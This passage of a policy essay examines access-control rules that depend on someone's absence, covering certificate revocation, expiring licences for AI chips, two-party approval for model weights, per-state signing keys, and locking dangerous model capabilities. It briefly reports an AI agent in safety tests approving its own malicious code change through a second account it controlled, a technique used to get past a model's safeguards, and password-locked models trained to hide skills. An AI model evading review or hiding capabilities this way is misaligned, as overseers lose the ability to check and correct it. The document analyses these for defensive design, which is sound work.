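4. The second transaction puts the 5,000 bitcoin under the control of A and B, but it must spend the tiny sum too. If X has already spent it, the ledger rejects the transaction.

A and B gain nothing by holding back the first transaction, because X's day begins only when that transaction appears on the ledger. The design assumes that X has at least one working route to the ledger during that day, so it doesn't protect X if the others block all access, for example by physically confining X.

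It also cannot stop a live party from pretending to be unavailable, which Zhang and colleagues' definition of security allows for. When the concern is a lost key, the harm is limited, because a person who pretends gives up their own power over the money. The harm is greater with an absence condition, because a director under investigation could ignore the challenge, count as absent, and go on advising A in private.

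Even when a group correctly finds that a member is absent, it must still decide which rule should apply next. Zhang and colleagues give the example of four parties who decide by majority, so that three must agree. If one disappears, the other three must be unanimous. If the rule then changed to a majority of the remaining three, two could act without the third, who would lose a veto. Both rules are monotone, but the switch from one to the other depends on a member's absence.

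### Revocation lists and short-lived certificates

Computer security has a long-running dispute about a rule of this kind. A certificate is a signed statement about a key, such as that it belongs to Alice or that its holder may enter a building. The issuer may need to cancel it early, for example if Alice leaves the company or someone steals her key. Traditionally, the issuer publishes a signed revocation list of all cancelled certificates that have not yet expired. Anyone who relies on a certificate checks that it is in date and not on the latest list.

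In *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, Li and Feigenbaum (2001) traced the difficulty of revocation to the need to establish that the issuer has not revoked a certificate. Validity is non-monotone in time, because a certificate that is valid today may be invalid tomorrow. A person checking a certificate therefore needs complete and current information about revocations, which no large network can deliver to everyone at once.

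Web browsers ran into this problem when they asked an issuer's server whether a website's certificate was still good. If no answer came, the browser could accept the certificate anyway (soft-fail) or reject it (hard-fail). According to ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on a web security blog, everyone used soft-fail, because status servers were sometimes unreachable, hotel networks blocked them until guests logged in, and with hard-fail an attack on one status server could have taken down many websites. But an attacker who impersonates a website usually has to intercept the victim's traffic, and can then block the status check so the browser accepts the certificate. An earlier ImperialViolet post (2012) compared soft-fail checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Soft-fail checks are more useful when blocking them takes extra work. For example, someone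 who emails a malicious program may have no way to interfere with the recipient's connection.

Rivest (1998), in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, had already suggested that whoever presents a certificate should also present recent evidence that it still holds, so that the reader need not rely on the absence of a revocation notice. The simplest such evidence is a newly issued certificate. An ordinary certificate is good until it expires, unless the reader hears that the issuer has revoked it. Rivest preferred one that is good "until the expiration date. Period." If certificates last only a few days, the issuer can cancel one by declining to renew it. An attacker who blocks the renewal causes a refusal, whereas under soft-fail an attacker who blocked the revocation check gained access.

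Rivest argued that the person relying on a certificate should decide how recent the evidence must be, because that person suffers if the evidence is wrong. An electronic lock on a sensitive room might open only with proof of employment no more than a day old, which a weekly revocation list cannot provide.

Rivest proposed bureaus that collect reports of compromised keys. A bureau would issue a "certificate of health" stating that it had received no such report about a key. This gives the checker a positive statement to look for, but the bureau still relies on a lack of reports. If a report never reaches the bureau, it will go on certifying a stolen key. A custodian who certifies X's absence because nobody has reported seeing X makes the same mistake.

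Li and Feigenbaum defended revocation lists against the charge that they contain only negative information. A complete, dated list also confirms every certificate that it leaves out. They suggested reading a certificate as a record of what its issuer believed at a particular time, which remains true whatever happens later. A new list that omits the certificate moves that time forward. Suppose a certificate is valid from t₁ to t₂, and its latest confirmation dates from t_f. At time t_u it passes if

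t₁ ≤ t_u ≤ t₂ and t_f ≥ t_u − d,

where d is the greatest age that the person relying on it will accept. Say a certificate is valid throughout March, and a complete list dated 8 March does not include it. On 10 March it passes if d is a week and fails if d is a day. If later lists go missing, it eventually fails for everyone who has set a limit. A system that only sends out individual revocation notices lacks this protection, because a certificate keeps passing if its notice goes astray.

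People also disagreed about who should choose d. McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, challenged Rivest's case against the lists. They argued that in online shopping the merchant risks its reputation, while the customer has only limited liability for card fraud. Li and Feigenbaum replied that the customer or the customer's insurer still bears the main risk of a fraudulent transaction, and that only the customer can enforce the limit when the transaction takes place.

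The same test works for a statement of absence. Suppose the custodian K certifies at 14:00 that X is taking no part, and the checker accepts statements up to an hour old. A and B can then act until 15:00, even if X joins them at 14:05. A smaller d shortens this period, but K must check more often. Blocking K's statements now prevents the decision, so A and B no longer gain by cutting off communication.

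### Chips that need a current licence

Some proposals for controlling AI chips require fresh permission for the same reason. An order to switch off a chip, like a revocation notice, can be blocked, in this case by the owner of a smuggled chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. The chip must therefore stop by itself unless it has recently received permission to continue, much as a dead man's switch stops a train when the driver no longer responds.

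*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that could run on existing chips. Each licence contains one chip's identity, a serial number, an allowance of clock cycles and a regulator's signature. The chip checks the signature and identity, and accepts the licence only if its serial number is higher than any the chip has already used. It then counts down the allowance and halts at zero. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second. The regulator can end the chip's use by issuing no more licences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can deliver the licence on a physical drive.

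Owners might save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed evidence from the chip that it has used its old licences before they grant more. An owner might also tamper with the chip. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a version in firmware (the chip's built-in software) is very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state, though security cameras might help. Petrie's later design puts thousands of small checking circuits on each chip, so that an attacker has to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5% of a current chip's area. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed hardware-enforced licensing as a matter for research and development.

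*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls such licences a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could press after the chips are in use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could continue at reduced capacity after a licence runs out, instead of stopping completely.

An expiring licence still rewards silencing people if the decision to renew it depends on objections. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people affected by an AI agent decide, period by period, whether it gets a new licence to use computing power. Supporters and objectors contribute a special currency, and each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who give 4 units each have a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100. If three objectors give 16 units each,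 their strength is (3 × 4)² = 144, and the agent stops. But if somebody blocks two of the objections, the objectors' strength falls to 16, and the agent can continue if the required margin is no more than 84. Blocking supporters has the opposite effect. The paper excludes catastrophic and irreversible harms from this mechanism and leaves them to a separate safety limit that no amount of support can override.

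If chips need licences signed by a regulator, the regulator can stop every chip by doing nothing. It may do so deliberately, or because of a strike, a bankruptcy or a cyberattack. Petrie considers the worst case, in which an attacker destroys all copies of the signing keys and so disables the chips permanently. Keeping back-up keys in several places reduces that danger but makes theft easier, and anyone who steals a key can issue unlimited licences. An attacker could also cut the network that carries the renewals. Petrie therefore recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as backups. A longer licence gives engineers more time to restore the connection, but it lets a chip run longer after the regulator decides to stop it.

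Requiring several signatures makes theft harder but stoppages more likely. Suppose five bodies must all sign a weekly renewal, and each independently misses 1% of them. The chance that at least one signature is missing is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, which means two or three missed renewals a year. If any four signatures are enough, the chance of a missed renewal falls to about 0.1%, or one in twenty years, but no single body can then stop a renewal by refusing to sign.

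## Shared control of AI today and where exclusion rules are wanted

AI companies already use shared control to protect their models' weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes what an employee must do to access the weights of Anthropic's Claude models.

1. The employee logs in with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for needing the weights.
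3. A second person approves the request at that moment.
4. The permission expires by itself after a limited period.

Two-party approval was meant to end persistent, high-privilege access to Anthropic's model weights, according to an October 2024 plan on the company's website (Anthropic, 2026). By February 2026, Anthropic was also applying the rule to other sensitive resources. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post summarising the company's report on its own risks, lists two-party approval among ten controls on the weights. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not reveal which six.

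The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July promises protections at least as robust as those of 2025 but lets the specifics change. The company could therefore replace two-party approval with something it considered equally strong.

OpenAI described a similar arrangement in June 2024, in which several people must approve access to stored weights and that access expires after a limited time. RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights in the same year. The fourth level should withstand most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic recommends roughly this level to the whole industry for models that could automate AI research, but does not commit to reaching it on its own.

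### What two approvals protect against

The two-party rule is monotone because a third colleague joining the request never cancels the second's approval. The rule also does not count the requester's own consent. Not counting someone's consent is the mildest of the three meanings of "absent".

Anthropic's security claims exclude "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition covers everyone entitled to make a request under the two-party rule. Anthropic presents the rule mainly as a defence against an outsider who takes over one employee's account, and makes no promise about two employees who conspire.

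How much the rule helps against outsiders depends on how many people can take part. Suppose that any two of 100 employees can open the weights between them, and that each account independently has a 1% chance of falling to an attacker in a given year. The chance that the attacker gets at least one account is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The chance of getting at least two is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹,

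or about 26%. With 20 employees instead of 100, the two figures are 18% and 1.7%. In this example, shortening the list of approvers does more good than adding the second approval.

### Chips that answer to several governments

Proposals for international control would extend the same kind of rule from employees to states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor could report on how the owner uses the chip, or block any computation that breaks a set of rules. The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. In the fully international version, changing the rules would need signatures from certain key states or from a large majority of the participants. The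 chips could also require several states to approve each large training run.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that different kinds of update could need approval from different parties and depend on further conditions. They estimate that, from the day a manufacturer starts work, chips with the processor built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development. Retrofitted parts could arrive sooner but would be easier to detach.

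Petrie and colleagues also suggest designing chips to stop working unless they install an update about every three months. If every update needed signatures from four of five states, any two states could halt all the chips by refusing to sign.

Joint cryptographic control of training runs is less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the April 2026 taxonomy, gives it the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative", and reports that no prototype exists. Nobody has settled how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, or how much delay the approvals would add. The taxonomy also finds that proposals to let several jurisdictions jointly disable chips are still concepts without a detailed design.

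All these rules are monotone as long as they require signatures from all the parties, from a majority or from certain named states. The taxonomy also leaves open what to do when a signatory does not respond, and the answer could make a rule non-monotone. If the others may go ahead after a deadline unless the missing signatory objects, a message from that signatory can stop a run that silence would have allowed. "Absent" then means "has not objected", and the rule has all the difficulties of timeouts.

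### A non-monotone rule already in use

Anthropic's policy contains one plainly non-monotone rule, which covers the outside experts who review the company's risk reports. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The people who carry out the review, and everyone above them in their organisation, must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Two eligible reviewers therefore become an ineligible team if a colleague who owns Anthropic shares joins them. The rule has the same form as Li and Wang's requirement that everyone in a group be an accountant.

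People enforce this rule without cryptography. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, has had to approve the choice. Anthropic and the Trust both rely on what the reviewers disclose, so a reviewer who conceals a shareholding looks the same to them as one who has none. Similarly, if a policy excludes doctors, a doctor who left out the word "doctor" could pass a careless policy checker.

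### Six cases for exclusion

Several other situations call for keeping somebody out, but they do not all call for the same kind of absence.

| Situation | What "absent" should mean | Suitable mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| An employee approves their own request | consent does not count | a policy checker that ignores the requester's approval |
| A thief signs with a stolen key | consent does not count | revocation, then new shares or a new secret |
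| A signatory does not answer | has not objected | an objection period with a public record |
| An executive is under investigation | taking no part | no share, suspended access and a statement of absence |
| A state is the subject of a decision | consent does not count | a separate key for decisions about that state |
| A developer's safety evidence is under review | consent does not count | outside reviewers who decide without the developer |

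A checker can easily ignore a requester's own approval if each person has only one account. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports that, in tests the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, an AI agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and used a second account it controlled to approve it. Tying each account to a person and a physical key makes this harder.

When a key is stolen, discovering the theft takes longer than containing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it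 within 90 minutes. The contractors did not obtain any model weights.

### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director, and removed Greg Brockman, the chair, from the board. They made the decision without Altman and Brockman, but the vote did not require the pair's absence, since the four could have outvoted them at a full meeting. Helen Toner, one of the four, later explained that they kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board if he learned of it.

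The four directors thus wanted Altman to be absent in the strictest sense, taking no part at all, and he was absent only until they announced their decision. Most of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and Altman was chief executive again within a week. Three of the four directors lost their seats. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, he kept a seat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

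OpenAI uses a simpler method to keep its chief executive, Sam Altman, out of its safety committee's decisions, which is to leave him off the committee. He was a member when the board created it in May 2024. In September OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee without him, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with the authority to delay a model's release. The terms of the 2025 restructuring kept the committee under the OpenAI Foundation and let it halt a release. They also gave Kolter a seat on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.

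This is equivalent to giving X no share. Altman's consent cannot count toward the committee's majority, and nobody has to check whether he is present. But the committee learns about new models from briefings by the company's leadership, so the people it oversees still choose much of what it hears.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out its safety policy and is among those who receive staff reports of suspected breaches. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. This requirement ensures that someone senior to the officer sees the complaint, but unlike an exclusion rule, it does not bar the officer from seeing it too.

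To investigate an executive who might destroy evidence, investigators would have to obtain a statement of absence for each meeting, suspend the executive's access to the files, and make sure that the executive could not order a subordinate to restore it. Anthropic recommends that, once models can automate AI research, developers adopt internal controls that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". This recommendation is part of Anthropic's advice to the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow unconditionally.

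### When a developer judges its own evidence

The developer of a model has an interest in whether it is judged safe. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of its own risks is adequate. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the same risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. This makes approval harder to get, but the rule is still monotone and the chief executive still takes part.

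The policy requires an outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The trust can also request a review. The reviewers publish their comments, but the company's executives make the final decision. The strict rule about financial interests applies to the reviewers and not to the executives.

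A stricter policy could give the decision to outsiders, but it could not sensibly exclude the developer altogether. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR could not have examined that evidence if Anthropic had taken no part. Reviewers can need a developer's testimony even when its consent is worthless, and they then have to judge whether the testimony is complete.

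### Five states and five keys

Cryptography can do more for a committee of states, because such a committee can issue its decisions as signed orders to chips. Suppose five states, P, Q, R, S and T, jointly control the AI chips on their territories. An order might permit a large training run in P or disable P's chips. If all five share one signing key and any three can sign, P can vote on its own training run.

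To prevent this, a dealer makes five keys, one for decisions about each state. The dealer shares each key among the other four states, so that any three of them can sign. This is ordinary threshold sharing five times over. Since the threshold is three, each key needs a quadratic curve. Let the key for decisions about P be 7, on the curve

q(x) = 7 + 2x + x² (mod 11).

Q receives q(1) = 10, R receives q(2) = 15, which is 4, S receives q(3) = 22, which is 0, and T receives q(4) = 31, which is 9. For the points at 1, 2 and 3, the interpolation weights are 3, −3 and 1. Q, R and S can therefore compute

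3 × 10 − 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 18,

which is 7. (In practice they would use threshold signatures, so that nobody ever learned the key.) P has no point on this curve. P does hold shares of the other four keys, but the dealer made those with separate random numbers, and they reveal nothing about this one.

Each state holds four shares, one for each of the other states, which makes 20 in all. A sixth key, for decisions that concern no particular state, would give each state one more share.

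The table shows how many of the other four states must sign an order about P under different rules.

| Rule | If P supports the order | If P opposes the order |
|---|---|---|
| One key, any three of five | 2 | 3 |
| One key, any four of five | 3 | 4 |
| One key, all five | 4 | impossible |
| Separate key, any three of the other four | 3 | 3 |

With separate keys, P's own view makes no difference. Compared with the three-of-five rule, P now needs three supporters for its training run instead of two. But disabling P's chips is no easier than before, because P would never have signed that order. Exclusion makes action against P easier only if the old rule required so many signatures that P's refusal mattered, as it does when four or five are needed.

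### What the separate keys leave out

The keys remove P's vote but not its influence. P can attend the meeting, threaten the others with tariffs or offer them money. It can also trade votes, because it holds a share of every other state's key. Two refusals block a three-of-four key. If P, Q and R promise to protect each other, all three are safe, because whichever of them is the subject, the other two refuse to sign. A pact between two states fails because the three outside it can still sign.

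Somebody also has to decide which key an order needs. If a training run uses data centres in both P and Q, each state could vote on the other's half. Excluding both requires a separate key for the pair, shared among the remaining three states. Each state is outside six of the ten possible pairs, so it would hold six more shares, for a total of ten.

A chip in P must then accept only orders signed with the key for decisions about P and reject all others, so it must be able to determine its location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* presents a way to estimate a chip's location from how long signals take to travel between the chip and trusted servers, and describes a software version as feasible in the near term. Each key enforces a monotone rule, and the chip acts as a policy checker that applies the exclusion by choosing which key to accept. Petrie and Aarne's design could accommodate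 this arrangement because it has different signatories for different updates.

### Who decides who is excluded

The main argument for exclusion is that an interested party may vote for itself whatever the evidence. In a close decision, that one vote can decide the outcome, as P's does under the three-of-five rule. Exclusion also makes a verdict more believable to outsiders. Anthropic wants the public to trust its reviewers' judgments, and the public would find it hard to trust a reviewer who owned shares in the company. If an executive could punish voters, keeping the executive out of the room also lets them speak more freely.

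The main argument against exclusion rules is that whoever decides which parties are interested gains power over the result. Suppose P, S and T favour a joint research centre, and Q and R oppose it. Under the general three-of-five rule, the proposal passes. If an official who has no vote rules that the centre is a decision about P, then P cannot sign, and the proposal fails because S and T are one signature short.

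Exclusions can also leave a body unable to act. In 1951, Egypt wanted to exclude five Security Council members from the Suez vote. If those five had agreed to abstain, only six members would have remained, one too few to adopt anything. Lowering the threshold whenever a member is excluded avoids the deadlock, but then a small group can act after excluding enough of its opponents.

In Petrie and Aarne's design, updates could change the rules for accepting later updates. If three of five states could approve such a change, they could permanently remove the other two. Requiring unanimity for membership changes would protect the minority, but every state could then veto its own removal.

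States may also refuse to join. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects many to reject a system that lets others disable their chips remotely. A veto over orders about itself would make a state feel safer, but it would defeat the purpose of the separate keys. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that, even after joining, any state able to manufacture chips could gradually withdraw by making some without the second processor. Small states are therefore the most likely to accept a decision that excludes them, and the few states that can build advanced chips are the least likely.

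These objections are weaker when a recorded fact determines who is excluded, such as the name on an access request or the country where a chip is located, because officials then have little room to manipulate the result. They have much more room when a rule excludes people for a "conflict of interest". For that kind of rule, it helps to name the excluded parties before anybody knows how they will vote, to let them submit evidence, and to have a body with no stake in the outcome decide who is excluded. Anthropic's rule for choosing reviewers gives partial protection, since the trust can reject the names the company proposes but cannot appoint a reviewer the company has not selected.

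## Locking a dangerous capability behind an absence condition

Suppose the owner of an AI model makes one of its abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, available only when no excluded person is in the session. A session includes everybody who sends the model instructions or sees its answers. A and B may then use the ability together, but they must stop if X, who is excluded, joins them, so the policy is non-monotone. The owner can apply the test when handing over the model's weights or when a service receives each request, or can train the model to apply it.

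### Releasing a key for encrypted weights

The owner encrypts the weights, gives the encrypted file to A and B, and leaves the key with K, an independent custodian. Later, A and B want to use the model.

1. At 9:00 they ask K for the key.
2. K checks who is taking part and finds that X is not.
3. At 9:05 K sends the key to their machine.
4. The machine decrypts the weights and loads them into memory.
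5. At 9:30 X sits down next to A and types a question, and the model answers it.

K tested the condition once, at step 2, and the test was correct. K can refuse to release the key again, but A and B no longer need it. They can save the decrypted weights, run them on another machine with anyone present, or give X a copy.

A and B already have a copy that works without any key, so replacing the secret, the remedy for the mask r in the directors' scheme, does not help here.

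The size of the file gives some protection to an owner who controls the data centre. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, and more than nine days at ten megabits per second. An owner who limits outgoing traffic may therefore notice a theft before it is complete. In this example A and B control the data centre, so the owner lacks this protection.

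A better version never gives A and B the decrypted weights. K sends the key only to a sealed device that has proved, by attestation, that its program answers questions and never exports the weights. If the device also needs a new licence every hour, K can check for X every hour. A licence issued at 9:05 runs until 10:05, so X, who arrived at 9:30, gets 35 minutes instead of unlimited use. The device now acts as a small policy checker. A shorter licence would reduce X's time further, provided that K can find out who is in the session.

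### A service that checks each request

Most users of the strongest models never receive the weights. They send requests to a service that runs the model on the provider's computers and returns the answers. The provider can check every request and cut off an account between messages.

The provider sees only an account, a login or access key, and the text of the request. If A is logged in and X is reading A's screen, the request looks the same as it would if A were alone. X can also send questions through A, or through a program that uses A's access key. The provider can test the absence condition as often as it likes, but each test covers only the account, not who else is reading or sending messages through it.

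In June 2026, Anthropic had to apply a condition of this kind at short notice. It had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

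### Was the June directive an absence condition?

If the order is read as a rule about individual users, it does not impose an absence condition. The provider serves an American and refuses a foreigner, and the American's access does not depend on whether the foreigner also asks. Attribute-based encryption has the same limit.

American export law restricts more than individual logins. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. *Deemed Export*, a guide from the American research laboratory SLAC, lists conversations and visual inspection as possible forms of release. An engineer may therefore study a controlled design alone, but not while a foreign colleague looks on, unless the colleague has a licence or an exemption. This is a true absence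 condition, and it applies even if the colleague says nothing.

The letters that later relaxed the order mention deemed exports by name, so the government had these rules in mind. It is less clear that reading a model's answer on a colleague's screen would count as a release of the model, since the rules are about technology and source code. Shared tools are an easier case. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might have to control indirect access through internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that passes prompts to the model. An American team's tool could then become unlawful as soon as a foreign colleague began to use it, so the directive worked as an absence condition for such a tool.

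The order also seems to have been broader than the usual rules, which exempt permanent residents of the United States and certain protected people. The wording Anthropic reported was "any foreign national", without exceptions.

### How the order was carried out and ended

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". This was Crampton and Morisset's rule of refusing when the answer is unknown, applied to all customers, including every American.

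Identity checks would have helped with part of the problem. That month Anthropic added a clause to its privacy policy allowing it to ask some users for a government identity document, such as a driving licence or passport. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* doubted that this would bring the model back. An American passport establishes nationality, which a driving licence normally does not, so it turns the negative test "not a foreign national" into a positive one, "a US citizen". But it proves this only about its holder, not about anyone else who uses the account.

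Laboratories have enforced similar conditions for years by controlling who can enter the room as well as who can log in. The University of South Alabama, for example, tells its researchers to write plans that prevent visual, physical and electronic access by unauthorised people who are not "U.S. persons". This is practical for a project with a known staff and a lockable room, but a provider with customers around the world doesn't control the rooms they work in.

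The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, which also cleared the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. The letter replaced the condition that no foreigner has access, which Anthropic could not test, with a list of customers that it could check.

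Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Eligibility was therefore non-monotone in time, like a certificate's validity, and a provider using an old list could keep serving a customer the government had removed.

Fable 5 stayed off until the second step. On 30 June the government dropped the licence requirement for both models, and access to Fable 5 began to return the next day. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search for security weaknesses and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers, to block the technique that had prompted the order. Amazon's researchers had used that technique to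 get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities.

So nobody enforced the directive as written. For two weeks Anthropic enforced a much stricter rule that gave no customer access. That rule was followed by a list of organisations approved to use one of the models, and finally by safeguards that depend on what a user asks for, regardless of nationality.

### Asking for proof of eligibility

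Anthropic's current models follow the same approach. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are again one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Users must apply for access to Mythos.

A provider that tried to keep out bad actors by name would need a complete list of them and would have to recognise each one behind a new account. A provider with two versions of the model doesn't need the list, because it gives Fable, the safer version, to anyone it knows nothing about. An honest user who can't produce documents still has a very capable model for work that doesn't need the dangerous capability.

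Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what applicants for security work must prove. Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must supply their legal name, address and registration number. Both must describe their security work. There are three tiers, and individuals can apply only for the lowest. It covers defensive tasks such as analysing malware. A firm that wants to test its clients' defences by attacking them needs the middle tier and must provide evidence such as a recognised testing accreditation. The highest tier is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

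These checks establish who applied, but not who is using the access six weeks later. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine a related problem, the access that outside evaluators need to unreleased and released models. They list stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose among seven categories of risk, and recommend access that expires. Anthropic's programme applies this to access keys, which organisations in the lowest tier must replace at least every seven days. If a key is replaced every seven days, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for three and a half more days on average. From 15 December 2026 that tier will no longer allow long-lived keys.

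The programme also limits what reaches people outside the approved group. An approved firm may get permission to use the model for customers if its own staff operate it and review the results. The customers receive only the finished work and never type a prompt or see the model's raw output. This is a sensible substitute for an absence condition. The provider cannot tell whether a customer is in the room, but it can forbid the firm to give the customer anything they would gain by being there, and it can remove the firm from the programme for breaking the rule.

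One of the programme's rules is non-monotone. The middle tier allows up to 75 users and the highest up to 25, including the organisation's administrators. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Adding a seventy-sixth user to a middle-tier organisation therefore removes access for the other 75 as well. Anthropic can enforce this because its own records show every account with a seat, much as Gerrit's records show every vote. However, a seventy-sixth person can still get around the rule by borrowing a colleague's login.

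Positive lists give power to whoever keeps them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence institute RUSI's commentary on the June directive, complained that companies and governments were deciding access case by case, and asked who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those left out. Anthropic now publishes the evidence it wants for most tiers, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An applicant who cannot get the necessary papers, perhaps because no accreditation body operates in their country, is shut out whether or not they are dangerous. This is a drawback of asking for proof, and an absence condition would avoid it if anyone could make one work.

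### Training the condition into the model

A provider can also build the lock into the model through training. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to use certain skills only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. The purpose was to test which evaluation methods could find hidden skills. The lock is weak as an access control because the researchers recovered the locked skills by training the models further, which anyone who holds the weights can attempt.

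*SudoLM* (2025) applied the idea to access control by training a model to use a protected body of knowledge only when the prompt contained a secret key.

Both designs require something to be present in the prompt. An absence condition would require the opposite, for example "answer unless X is in the conversation". The model could apply that rule only if the text showed that X was there. X can leave out the name, and the model then receives the same text as it would if X were absent. Perfect training could not help, because the model cannot respond differently to identical inputs. (It may choose its words at random, but the odds are the same in both cases.)

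If the provider supplies reliable facts about the user, the question becomes whether the model follows the rules. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested this with questions to databases. Each user had a role, and the role determined which tables and columns the user could read. They compared three designs:

- giving the model the policy in its instructions, sometimes with examples;
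- having a second step check the model's database query against the policy;
- training the model on examples until it learned to respect permissions.

The second step made models less likely to permit a forbidden question. Training gave a better balance between refusing forbidden questions and answering permitted ones correctly. Longer and more complicated policies made all three designs less reliable.

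*OrgAccess* (2025) tested models on the rules of an imaginary organisation with 40 types of permission. It had 40,000 easy cases with one permission each, 10,000 with three, and 20,000 hard ones with five, some of which conflicted. GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, had an F1 score of 0.27 on the hard cases. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Current models are far more capable, so the score is a poor guide to their performance. The drop from simple rules to combined ones matters more to a designer, because an absence condition is always added to another rule.

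Models have also had trouble with negation. *This Is Not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could judge about 400,000 simple, general statements as true or false. Roughly two thirds of the statements contained a negation. The models did well on affirmative statements and much worse on negative ones. Extra training helped, but the improvement did not fully carry over to new kinds of negation. The study did not test access rules, and its models are now old. A provider who wants to rely on a rule such as "no contractors unless supervised" should test the current model on both that rule and its positive form.

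### What a test result can establish

Suppose testers send 3,000 forbidden requests to a trained model and it refuses all of them. If it really gave in once in a thousand times, the chance of seeing no failure would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

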